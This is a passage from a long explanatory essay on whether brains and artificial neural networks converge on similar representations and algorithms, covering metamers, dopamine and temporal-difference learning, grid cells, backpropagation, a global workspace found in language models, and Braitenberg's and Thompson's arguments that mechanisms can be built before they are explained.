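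These networks had not necessarily become more like brains. A higher α concentrates a network's activity in fewer directions, which makes that activity easier to predict from a small sample of neurons. Earlier measurements had put α at about 1 in the visual cortex, so the networks with the best reverse scores had a steeper decline than the brain. Recordings from many more neurons would help to show whether matches are missing because of the networks or because of the small sample.

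Thobani and colleagues propose comparing a network with a brain using the strictest kind of map that still works well between two brains of the same species. Matching each unit to one neuron would be too strict, since one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's. But a very flexible map could make different mechanisms look alike.

A linear map can also make similar networks look different. Thobani and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Each unit in these networks computes a total from its inputs, then applies a fixed function to produce its output. In the middle layers, a linear map from one network's unit outputs to another's was only moderately accurate, but it worked much better for the totals. When the team allowed for this function in recordings from 31 mice, they could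 also predict the activity of one mouse's neurons from other mice's more accurately. Failing to allow for it could partly explain the low scores between networks and brains.

They then compared several networks with fMRI recordings from people, using maps in both directions. The networks predicted the brain recordings about equally well, but the recordings better predicted the networks trained with an additional rule that nearby units in a layer should respond similarly. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to do this, perhaps because it saves wiring. The result suggests that some features of the brain's representations depend on its physical limits as well as on the task.

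### Pictures that look the same only to a network

Another way to compare two systems is to find out which differences each one does not detect. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the colour-sensitive cells in the eye. Researchers call such stimuli metamers. If a network processes pictures as people do, two pictures that produce the same response in the network should also look alike to people, or at least people should recognise the same thing in both.

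Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and gradually changed it until the activity it produced in one layer of a network matched the activity produced by a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog. Every later layer responds to the two pictures in the same way, so the network gives them the same label. The team then asked people what the altered noise showed.

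People could often recognise metamers for the early layers, but those for the late layers frequently looked like noise. The same happened with sounds and networks trained on hearing. Changes to the networks' training and design made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference. A network's score for predicting brain activity was also a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. Testing a network with a linear map might not reveal this problem, because researchers normally fit and test the map on natural pictures, which don't include metamers.

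Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. When another network did recognise them, people usually could as well. This agrees with Chen and Bonner's finding that the properties many networks share are more human-like than those peculiar to one. It supports a limited form of the universality claim, in which networks converge with people on some properties of pictures but each network ignores some differences that matter to people.

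### Whether better networks match brains better

If networks and brains were converging on one best solution, networks should become more like brains as they improve. They did for several years after 2014. But in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that on three benchmarks comparing networks with primate perception and neural responses, the similarity levelled off, and in some cases declined, as networks approached or exceeded human accuracy. Linsley and his colleagues suggest that the newer networks may have learned visual strategies that primates don't use.

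Shen and colleagues found instead that similarity to the brain continued to rise among the most accurate vision models, although with diminishing returns. They measured similarity using CKA on human fMRI, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), however, gives Linsley and colleagues some independent support. It compared the order of networks' layers with the order of visual areas in the human brain, and found a clearer correspondence in AlexNet, a network from 2012, than in two later designs.

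Most of these experiments also use passive viewing, which may make the match look closer than it would be in ordinary life. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two macaques as they either just looked at pictures or had to identify the objects in them. The researchers expected a closer match during the task, since the networks had learned to recognise objects, but it was weaker. The task may require signals that travel back and forth between brain areas, whereas many vision networks pass signals only forwards.

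A growing difference between trained networks and brains makes it less likely that a more accurate network will automatically explain how people see. It would not be evidence against the claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own.

### Language models and the brain's language areas

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to text. For one fMRI dataset, the best models explained nearly all the variance not attributed to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting the brain recordings. This suggested that the brain's language areas might also work by predicting upcoming words.

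Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and found simpler explanations for much of the match. In the main fMRI dataset, people read passages a few sentences long. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar recordings. The earlier study split the sentences at random between fitting the map and testing it, so a test sentence often had neighbours in the fitting set. When the researchers used the same procedure, a feature that captured only which sentences were close together in time, and nothing about their meaning, predicted the brain recordings better than the language models did.

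They then kept neighbouring sentences together so that this shortcut no longer worked. Untrained language models still predicted some brain activity, but no more than a sentence's length and position in the passage could explain. For trained models, length, position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, and grammar and context added a small amount. A shared mechanism for understanding sentences should show up mainly in how words combine, so this dataset provides little evidence for one.

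Language models can still predict brain activity in ways that such shortcuts don't explain. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes models that researchers trained further on brain recordings. These models predicted activity in new people listening to new stories, using features of speech beyond word length. Their internal order of processing also matched the brain's better than that of ordinary models did. But they needed brain data to do this, so ordinary training had evidently not produced a fully brain-like solution.

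Language models given only captions can predict activity in the human visual cortex. Some researchers had taken this as a sign that language shapes how people see. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) devised a control for this claim in *Monkey See, Model Knew*. If the claim were right, the models should do much worse at predicting activity in a monkey's visual cortex, since monkeys have no language.

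The team used 1,000 captioned photographs. They had fMRI recordings from four people and electrode recordings from six macaques, five from IT and one from V1. They gave the photographs to 13 vision models and five captions per photograph to 16 language models. The table shows the average accuracy of the predictions. Scores for people and monkeys aren't directly comparable, because the recording methods differ.

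| Brain area | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one monkey) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

The language models predicted the activity of the monkeys' high-level visual neurons fairly well, but they did poorly in early visual areas in both species. Conwell and colleagues also looked at the activity in the human visual cortex that the monkey recordings could not account for. If language had reshaped human vision, language models should explain more of this activity than vision models do, but they explained slightly less. The team concluded that language models match the visual cortex because descriptions of the world reflect its visual regularities. For instance, people mention forks and plates together because they see them together.

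This result fits the universalist view, since a macaque, a network trained on photographs and a network trained on text have very different sources of information but represent some of the same relations between scenes. Conwell and colleagues caution that the two kinds of network may be similar largely because their internet data overlap. They also cite evidence that the match with the visual cortex doesn't extend to descriptions of events over time or to more abstract properties of a picture.

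A language model that reads captions can predict IT neurons reasonably well, even though it performs none of the steps that lead from light on the retina to a recognised object. Good predictions alone therefore cannot show that an encoding model, such as a vision network, recognises objects the way the brain does. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that explaining a mechanism requires measuring and manipulating its parts. Researchers did this for the fruit fly's heading ring when they used light to move its bump of activity. They have no comparably complete account of how the primate visual cortex recognises objects.

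### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The evidence so far shows that networks and brains partly match, but researchers disagree about why. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to universality. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings. A network also has an Umwelt, set by its architecture, training data and objective.

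According to this hypothesis, two systems represent things alike to the extent that their constraints overlap, so vision networks resemble human brains because people took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals may represent obstacles. But they expect such representations to come from overlapping needs, and they don't think there is a single best model of the world that every capable system approaches.

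If all systems are approaching one best representation, the remaining differences between them should mostly be errors, and should shrink as systems gain capacity and data. The Umwelt hypothesis instead predicts lasting, systematic differences that suit each system's circumstances, with systems under similar constraints clustering together.

Bosch and colleagues cite several systematic differences. Some people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have a patch of visual cortex that responds to its characters. Most ordinary vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on overall shape. In 2025, Zejin Lu and colleagues, including Tim Kietzmann, a co-author of the Umwelt paper, made networks rely much more on shape by imitating how a child's vision develops. They started training with blurred pictures and gradually improved the sharpness, contrast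 and colour. This favours the Umwelt hypothesis, because a change in constraints rather than greater scale made the networks more human-like.

Some of the examples from other species are less persuasive. Mantis shrimps have up to sixteen types of photoreceptor and people have three for colour, but nobody claims that an animal should represent information its senses never receive. If the universality claim is limited to systems that face similar tasks in a similar world, it comes close to the Umwelt hypothesis, and the two differ only over how similar the tasks and data have to be.

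Universalists can answer that today's networks are too limited to test their claim. Huh and colleagues expected convergence among systems that handle many tasks, and most vision networks in these studies learned only a few. Chen and Bonner also found shared dimensions across varied architectures and objectives, so those constraints don't seem to need to match closely. Universalists can also point to the macaques, which learned to see without captions or internet photographs, yet networks still predict many of their neurons. But macaques inherited eyes and brains much like ours from ancestors we share, so overlapping constraints could also explain why those predictions succeed.

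Separating the hypotheses requires networks that learn under constraints much less like those on humans. Bosch and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of architectures, objectives and data, including neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, to find out where the similarity to human brains ends. The test pictures also need to be more varied. Bosch and colleagues cite a recent study in which networks that accurately predicted brain responses to natural scenes failed on synthetic images.

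In one version of the experiment, researchers could train some networks on photographs and others on the echoes a bat would receive in the same places, making both kinds steadily larger and more capable. They would then compare all the networks with brain recordings from people and bats, in both directions and against the similarity expected by chance. The universality claim predicts that the two kinds of network will become more alike in how they represent whatever both senses can detect, such as the shape and position of a tree, and that each will increasingly match both species. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that, however large the networks become, those trained on photographs will still match people better and those trained on echoes will still match bats better.

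## Mechanisms found in one kind of system and later in the other

A language model given only captions can predict the activity of a monkey's visual neurons, so a good correlation is weak evidence that two systems work the same way. A named algorithm is easier to test because it predicts what particular neurons should do. The model of the fruit fly's heading ring passed such a test. In several other cases, researchers described a mechanism in brains or machines and later looked for it in the other. The dates matter because a mechanism that engineers copied from animals doesn't show that brains and machines arrive at it separately.

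### Learning from reward

In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise signalled a shock, then played the noise together with a light. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, although it also came before every shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this by proposing that animals learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they expect and what they get. The noise already predicted the shock, so the rats had no error to learn from when the light was added.

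Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores the timing within it. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to learning from moment to moment, and in 1988 Sutton published a general method, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come and corrects it using the error:

δ = *r* + γ × *V*(next) − *V*(current)

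Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V*(current) is the estimate before this moment and *V*(next) is the estimate after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner raises *V*(current) a little if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative.

Suppose a cue appears at an unpredictable time and a reward of 1 follows. If γ is 1, the errors are:

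| | Error at the cue | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, with no reward | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when a monkey received juice. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that these responses matched the temporal-difference error.

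Later experiments tested the match more closely. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a cue when the reward it predicts is larger or more probable. They respond equally to cues with the same expected value, such as one that predicts a certain reward of 1 unit and one that predicts an even chance of 2. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's design with rewards in place of shocks and used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, as they should if dopamine acts as an error signal.

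*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* tested the equation. The experimenters stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, that seem to represent *V*. If *V* rises and then stays constant without reward, the error should jump and then settle at γ*V* − *V*, slightly below zero. With γ at 0.9, that would be −0.1 for a *V* of 1 and −0.2 for a *V* of 2. During long stimulation, the dopamine neurons settled below their normal activity, and lower still when the stimulation was faster.

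The basic algorithm cannot explain some results. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which animals first learned that stimulus A came before stimulus B, and later that B came before a reward. Dopamine neurons then responded to A, although A had never come before a reward. The basic algorithm would give A a value of zero, because B had no value yet when it followed A. The animals must have combined the two facts, perhaps using a model of how events follow one another.

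Temporal-difference learning is good evidence that a brain and a machine can use the same algorithm. Because Sutton and Barto started from theories of animal learning, it is poor evidence that the two would arrive at the same one independently. Its usefulness in machines does suggest that it isn't just a quirk of biology.

### Learning the range of possible rewards

Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates only the average reward, so it can't distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, at DeepMind, published a method that learns the whole distribution of possible rewards, and it improved scores on Atari video games.

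In a version that suits neurons, many units learn separate estimates. Each unit adjusts its estimate by *a*₊ times the error when the error is positive and by *a*₋ times the error when it is negative. For an even chance of 0 or 10, the estimate stops drifting where the two adjustments balance:

*V* = 10 × *a*₊ / (*a*₊ + *a*₋)

A unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at an estimate of 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one at 5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5. The spread of the estimates therefore shows how uncertain the reward is.

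If dopamine neurons work like this, they should respond differently to the same reward. A reward of 6 should make a neuron with a prediction of 7.5 fire less than usual and one with a prediction of 2.5 fire more. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported such differences in recordings from mice. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, neurons differed in the reward size at which their response changed from negative to positive and in how strongly they weighted good and bad surprises, and the two differences were correlated. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. The findings did not explain why neurons weight good and bad surprises differently, and the paper proposes that this could result from the way neurons scale their responses to reward.

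*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found similar diversity in single neurons in the front of the primate brain. These neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, which the theory predicts but the mouse recordings had not tested.

This is better evidence for the universality claim, because Bellemare and colleagues designed their method to improve a machine, before anyone had described it in dopamine neurons. The evidence isn't fully independent, since the algorithm they were improving had roots in animal psychology. It is also a case of engineers finding a mechanism first, though they used mathematics to find it and understood what they had built.

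Two papers published together in *Nature* extended the idea to time. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, reported that dopamine neurons in mice use different discount factors. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 gives the same value, 0.5, to a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 4 after three steps. If it also makes an estimate with a discount factor of 0.9, it can tell the two apart, because their values are then 0.9 and about 2.9. The other paper, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), found that the neurons together represent when rewards may come and how large they may be.

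The order of discovery is less clear for the multi-timescale algorithm. AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated* reports that Alexandre Pouget first devised it mathematically and that researchers at Harvard then applied it to their recordings. But Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already proposed that the brain contains many small learners with separate discount factors. They were trying to explain why people may take £100 today over £110 tomorrow but prefer the £110 if both payments are delayed by a year. A mixture of discount factors produces this reversal, which no single discount factor does.

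### The dispute over what dopamine signals

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks events that seem to be causally linked to something important, rather than signaling a prediction error. In their model, the animal looks back from a reward and works out which events came before it more often than expected by chance, whereas in temporal-difference learning it looks forward from a cue to the reward the cue predicts.

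In a simple experiment with one cue and one reward, the two accounts predict similar dopamine responses, so Schultz's original recordings don't show which is right. Varying the time between rewards is a better test. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. With ten times the gap, they needed about a tenth as many rewards, so the total learning time stayed about the same. This held over a 20-fold range in the number of rewards. The backward-looking model predicts this rule, but standard temporal-difference models don't unless someone adds it by hand.

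Other evidence favours the forward-looking model. Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's response to the original cue weakened more when these rewards came without warning than when a second cue announced them. The backward-looking model seemed to predict equal weakening, because the original cue did not precede the extra rewards in either case. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, every announced reward still followed a cue like the original, which would protect the original cue's association with reward.

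Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity*, offer a third account. They object that the usual models assume the brain has a built-in clock for every stimulus, and propose that it learns to represent the time intervals instead. The dispute remains open. If Jeong and colleagues are right, neuroscience's best-known example of an algorithm shared by brains and machines is really two different algorithms that resemble each other. The stimulation experiment in the nucleus accumbens counts against that, at least for one circuit, because the response followed the temporal-difference equation even without a cue or reward.

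### Grid cells in trained networks

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, Edvard and May-Britt Moser and their colleagues described grid cells in rats. Each cell fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells seem to help with path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

In 2018 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, trained networks on path integration and found units with grid-like patterns that nobody had written into the networks. The obvious interpretation was that grids are the natural solution to the task, and that evolution and training had both found it. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grids in networks that navigated by sight and grid-like behaviour in tasks unrelated to space, but the spatial grids appeared only with suitable training settings.

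Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete examined those settings in 2022 by training thousands of networks. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grids. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop them. The successful networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each respond to one location, and the simulated cells had to have an unusual profile, with activity in the centre and suppression around it. The width the researchers chose for this profile also set the spacing of the grid. When they made the simulated cells more varied, as place cells are in rats, the grids disappeared.

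Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier theory had predicted these results, including when grids would appear reliably and when they would be absent. According to the theory, the output a network has to learn can favour patterns with a particular spacing. When it does, and the units can't have negative activity, triangular grids fit best.

Both sides could be right about the experiments. The reply shows that the grids weren't accidents, but not that path integration alone leads to them. The networks that tracked their position without grids matter more for the universality claim, because they solved the same problem in another way. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and others obtained grids with several spacings, as in rats, without using place cells. They trained networks to have properties that a good code for space should have, such as giving different places clearly different representations.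 *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) also derives grid cells from a small set of constraints. So grids may be a common solution for systems that need such a code, but researchers chose the constraints knowing what they hoped to find.

Hand-built models made a more successful prediction. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes one of a family of models that extend the idea behind the heading ring to a sheet of neurons. These models predict that the neurons' combined activity will trace out the surface of a doughnut, because the pattern repeats in two directions. Richard Gardner and colleagues found this shape in recordings from rats in 2022, and it persisted during sleep. This is strong evidence about the brain's algorithm, but neuroscientists had designed the models to explain grid cells, so it isn't evidence that machines arrive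 at the same algorithm independently.

### Backpropagation and the brain

The learning rule behind nearly all modern AI came from the machine side. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, and neuroscientists have looked for something like it in brains ever since. It works out how far to shift each weight in three steps:

1. Run an example through the network and keep a record of every unit's activity.
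2. Start with the errors at the output and pass them back one layer at a time. To find a unit's share, multiply the error of each unit it feeds by the weight connecting them, add the results, and multiply by how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the activity coming in and the error of the unit that receives it.

Suppose a unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and their outputs are too low by 0.5 and 0.1. If the unit's response to its input is 1, its share of the error is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. Because the share is positive, more activity in the unit would reduce the overall error, although it would make the second output slightly worse.

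Francis Crick pointed out in 1989 that neurons seem unable to do this. A nerve fibre normally carries signals one way, so the brain would need separate fibres for the errors. These fibres would need the same weights as the forward connections, and nobody knows how they could copy those weights. Errors can be negative, but neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The errors also must not disturb the activity recorded in step 1, but feedback usually changes neurons' activity. To learn from a sequence, such as a sentence, a network also has to store its past activity and work back through it.

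The problem of copying weights turned out to be less serious than it looked. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and small networks still learned, because their forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. The method did badly on large collections of photographs. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues also trained the backward weights, without copying the forward ones, and nearly matched backpropagation.

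Valerio Francioni and colleagues tested in mice whether neurons in the cortex receive individual error signals. A single signal sent to every neuron, such as dopamine, can indicate that things went well or badly, but not which neurons should change. The team connected two small groups of neurons to a display. More activity in one group moved the display towards a target that earned a reward, and more activity in the other moved it away. The team recorded from each neuron's cell body and from its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other areas arrives.

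The dendrites received signals related to error and reward, with opposite signs in the two groups. The signals also predicted how each neuron's activity would change with learning, and when the team disrupted the signals, the mice learned less well. This is good evidence that the cortex can give different neurons different instructions. It doesn't show that the brain calculates those instructions by backpropagation, since several other learning rules also require neuron-specific signals.

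In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed one of these rules, which works in a different order. Under it, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and connections change afterwards. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon, but an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less smell next time. Under the proposed rule, other connections compensate, so the bear still expects the smell. Networks using the rule learned better than those using backpropagation in several tests that resemble situations animals face, such as learning from one example at a time.

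Hinton spent decades looking for ways the brain might do something like backpropagation before he suggested that machines may have the better learning rule. He argued that large language models have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain yet can answer questions about far more subjects than any person, so backpropagation may be better at packing knowledge into connections. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and combine their weight changes, whereas people have to share what they know through slow means such as speech.

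If Hinton is right, engineers already have a learning rule that works at least as well as the brain's, which neuroscientists have not yet identified. That would support the claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own. It would also weaken the claim that intelligence works the same way in brains and machines, because the two would learn differently, but only somewhat, since different learning rules can still produce similar representations.

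Which learning rule is better also depends on whether connections or experience are scarce. By the age of 13 a child has encountered perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. Hinton accepts that brains have many connections and little experience, while language models have fewer connections and more experience. The brain's rule may be better for learning with many connections and little experience, so engineers who want machines to learn from as few examples as people do might still need it.

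### A global workspace in language models

In the most recent case, no engineer designed the mechanism. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about it, remember it or use it in a new task. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later built on this theory, proposing that neurons with long fibres, especially in the front of the brain, do the broadcasting.

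*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of such a workspace. One is ignition, in which activity either spreads suddenly through much of the brain or dies away about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. The other is limited capacity, which is why people who concentrate on one thing can miss another in plain view.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported something similar in models made by their employer, Anthropic (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They looked for information that a model could put into words, even if it wasn't about to. For each layer they measured how a small change in activity affects the words the model goes on to produce, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. They use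 the name "J-space" for the space of activity that can be made by combining a few of these patterns. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

The team could then swap one pattern for another. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers. When the team swapped it for the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 similar questions. To test whether this effect was specific to the J-space, the team measured the model's representations of intermediate concepts by another method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed 61% of answers. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, changed 28% of answers, and only 6% when the team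 stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

Other tests compared flexible tasks with routine ones. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model also counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it, but the count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. This fits the theory's division between information that a system can use for any purpose and information confined to one routine.

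Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for systems that must chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. They also list important differences between the model and the brain. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model, not a dedicated set of cells. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a language model passes information forward through a fixed number of layers and can loop back only by producing words and reading them again. The model can also look up its earlier activity exactly, while human working memory fades in seconds.

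The evidence for the two signs is incomplete. When the text was ambiguous, the J-space switched quickly to one interpretation, which resembles ignition. But nobody has yet shown the sharp competition for entry that the theory describes. About 25 word patterns can be active at once, but they seem to express only about six separate ideas, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory.

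Some of the similarity may also come from the method. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses by Dehaene, Naccache and other invited experts. In it, researchers from the non-profit Eleos AI Research and a colleague accept that the models have a privileged set of representations, but doubt that these necessarily form one unified system. The representations might influence many parts of the model simply because the method selects for those with wide effects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the main results in another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but took no firm position on the comparison with the brain. He gives a simpler reason to expect a shared workspace. A model that reasons in several steps has to store intermediate results, and a common format lets many circuits use them.

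Nanda's argument would apply to brains too, so it supports the idea that the task favours some kind of shared store. But Gurnee and colleagues compared their models with a theory of the brain, not with recordings from one, and the theory is in dispute. In 2025 a large group of laboratories that included supporters of the theory tested some of its predictions in people looking at pictures. One prediction was a second burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, which the laboratories mostly failed to find.

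## Whether a mechanism can be built before it is explained

Whatever the J-space turns out to be, engineers built the models that contain it before anyone described it. According to the order claim, they will also build human cognition as a whole before anyone explains it. To judge this claim, we need to know why building a mechanism might be easier than explaining it, and how often that has been true.

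### Why inventing can be easier than analysing

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg gave the best-known reason a mechanism can be built before it is explained. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, he argued that inventing a machine is easier than analyzing one. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention, and illustrated it with a series of imaginary machines. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. Each sensor is wired to its own motor, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light.

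Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. Each motor's speed equals the reading of the sensor wired to it. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades, so it spends most of its time in the dark. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeding up until it hits the lamp. According to a University of Sussex summary of the book, Braitenberg expected people to call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive.

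*Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) quotes Braitenberg's explanation of the law. An inventor who knows the wiring can deduce what the vehicle will do. Inferring the wiring from behaviour alone takes longer, and an observer will tend to overestimate how complicated it is. Someone watching the crossed-wire vehicle might credit it with a memory of the lamp and a plan of attack.

Access to the inside doesn't always help. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) describe a real vehicle of this kind, which they built from a Lego robot and a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. When one of the robot's two ultrasonic "eyes" detected an obstacle, the robot stimulated the network at one of two places. A program then used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to identify which eye had sent the signal and steer the robot accordingly,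 and the robot avoided every obstacle.

The team then imagined a neuroscientist who didn't know this design and suspected that the information lay in the total number of spikes from moment to moment, whichever neurons produced them. A standard statistical method that used only these totals identified the correct eye about 90% of the time. Many neuroscientists would take that as good support for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis was wrong, because the robot didn't use the totals.

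The imagined neuroscientist relied on correlations alone. An experimenter who changed the totals but kept the order of firing would have found that the robot steered as before. So analysis can succeed if researchers can intervene, but intervening is much harder in a living brain than in a robot.

Braitenberg's law also has a gap. He said it was easy to create little machines that do "certain tricks", but an inventor can choose whichever tricks turn out to be easy. The order claim sets the requirement in advance. The machine must do everything human thinking does, and building it may be harder than analysing a system that already does. Some of Braitenberg's later vehicles suggest how a machine could meet such a requirement. As Shalizi explains in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, people copy these vehicles carelessly and stop copying any that destroy themselves or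 leave the laboratory. This selection can produce a vehicle that meets a fixed standard without anyone designing it. Shalizi also draws a more hopeful conclusion for neuroscience, that natural mechanisms may be simpler than they look.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used selection to produce an electronic circuit for telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a real chip whose logic cells a computer could rewire. The computer started with random wirings, tried each one on the chip, and scored it by how differently the chip responded to the two tones. It then bred the next generation from the best wirings, with random changes, and repeated the process thousands of times.

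An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock so that it could count the waves in a fixed time. In a hundredth of a second, the low tone completes 10 waves and the high tone 100. Thompson's circuit had no clock and needed only 37 logic cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that designers try to exclude, such as electromagnetic coupling. A later circuit distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop", and Davidson (2007) reports that Thompson did not know how that one worked either.

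In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, he and Paul Layzell later explained part of the tone circuit but reported that some of its inner workings remained obscure. So premise 2, that people can find a working mechanism without being able to explain it, can be true of a device with only 37 parts.

The circuit is evidence against the universality claim, though, because it relied on the quirks of one chip and behaved differently on others of the same type. This dependence also made it hard to use. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, written 25 years later, described evolved hardware as having no known mainstream application.

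### Simple functions in inscrutable circuits

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that brains are probably full of circuits like Thompson's. His main example is the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that makes the stomach muscles contract in rhythm. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it produces its rhythms.

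Byrnes took this example from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he did not check Cobb's references, but other research supports it. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simple model of part of the circuit, varying the strengths of its connections and the electrical properties of its neurons. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, often with very different settings. A wiring diagram alone therefore can't show how a particular lobster's circuit works.

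An engineer who needs a rhythm can ignore all this and write one line of code that calculates sin(2π*t*), which rises and falls once a second. Byrnes generalises from this example, arguing that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same thing.

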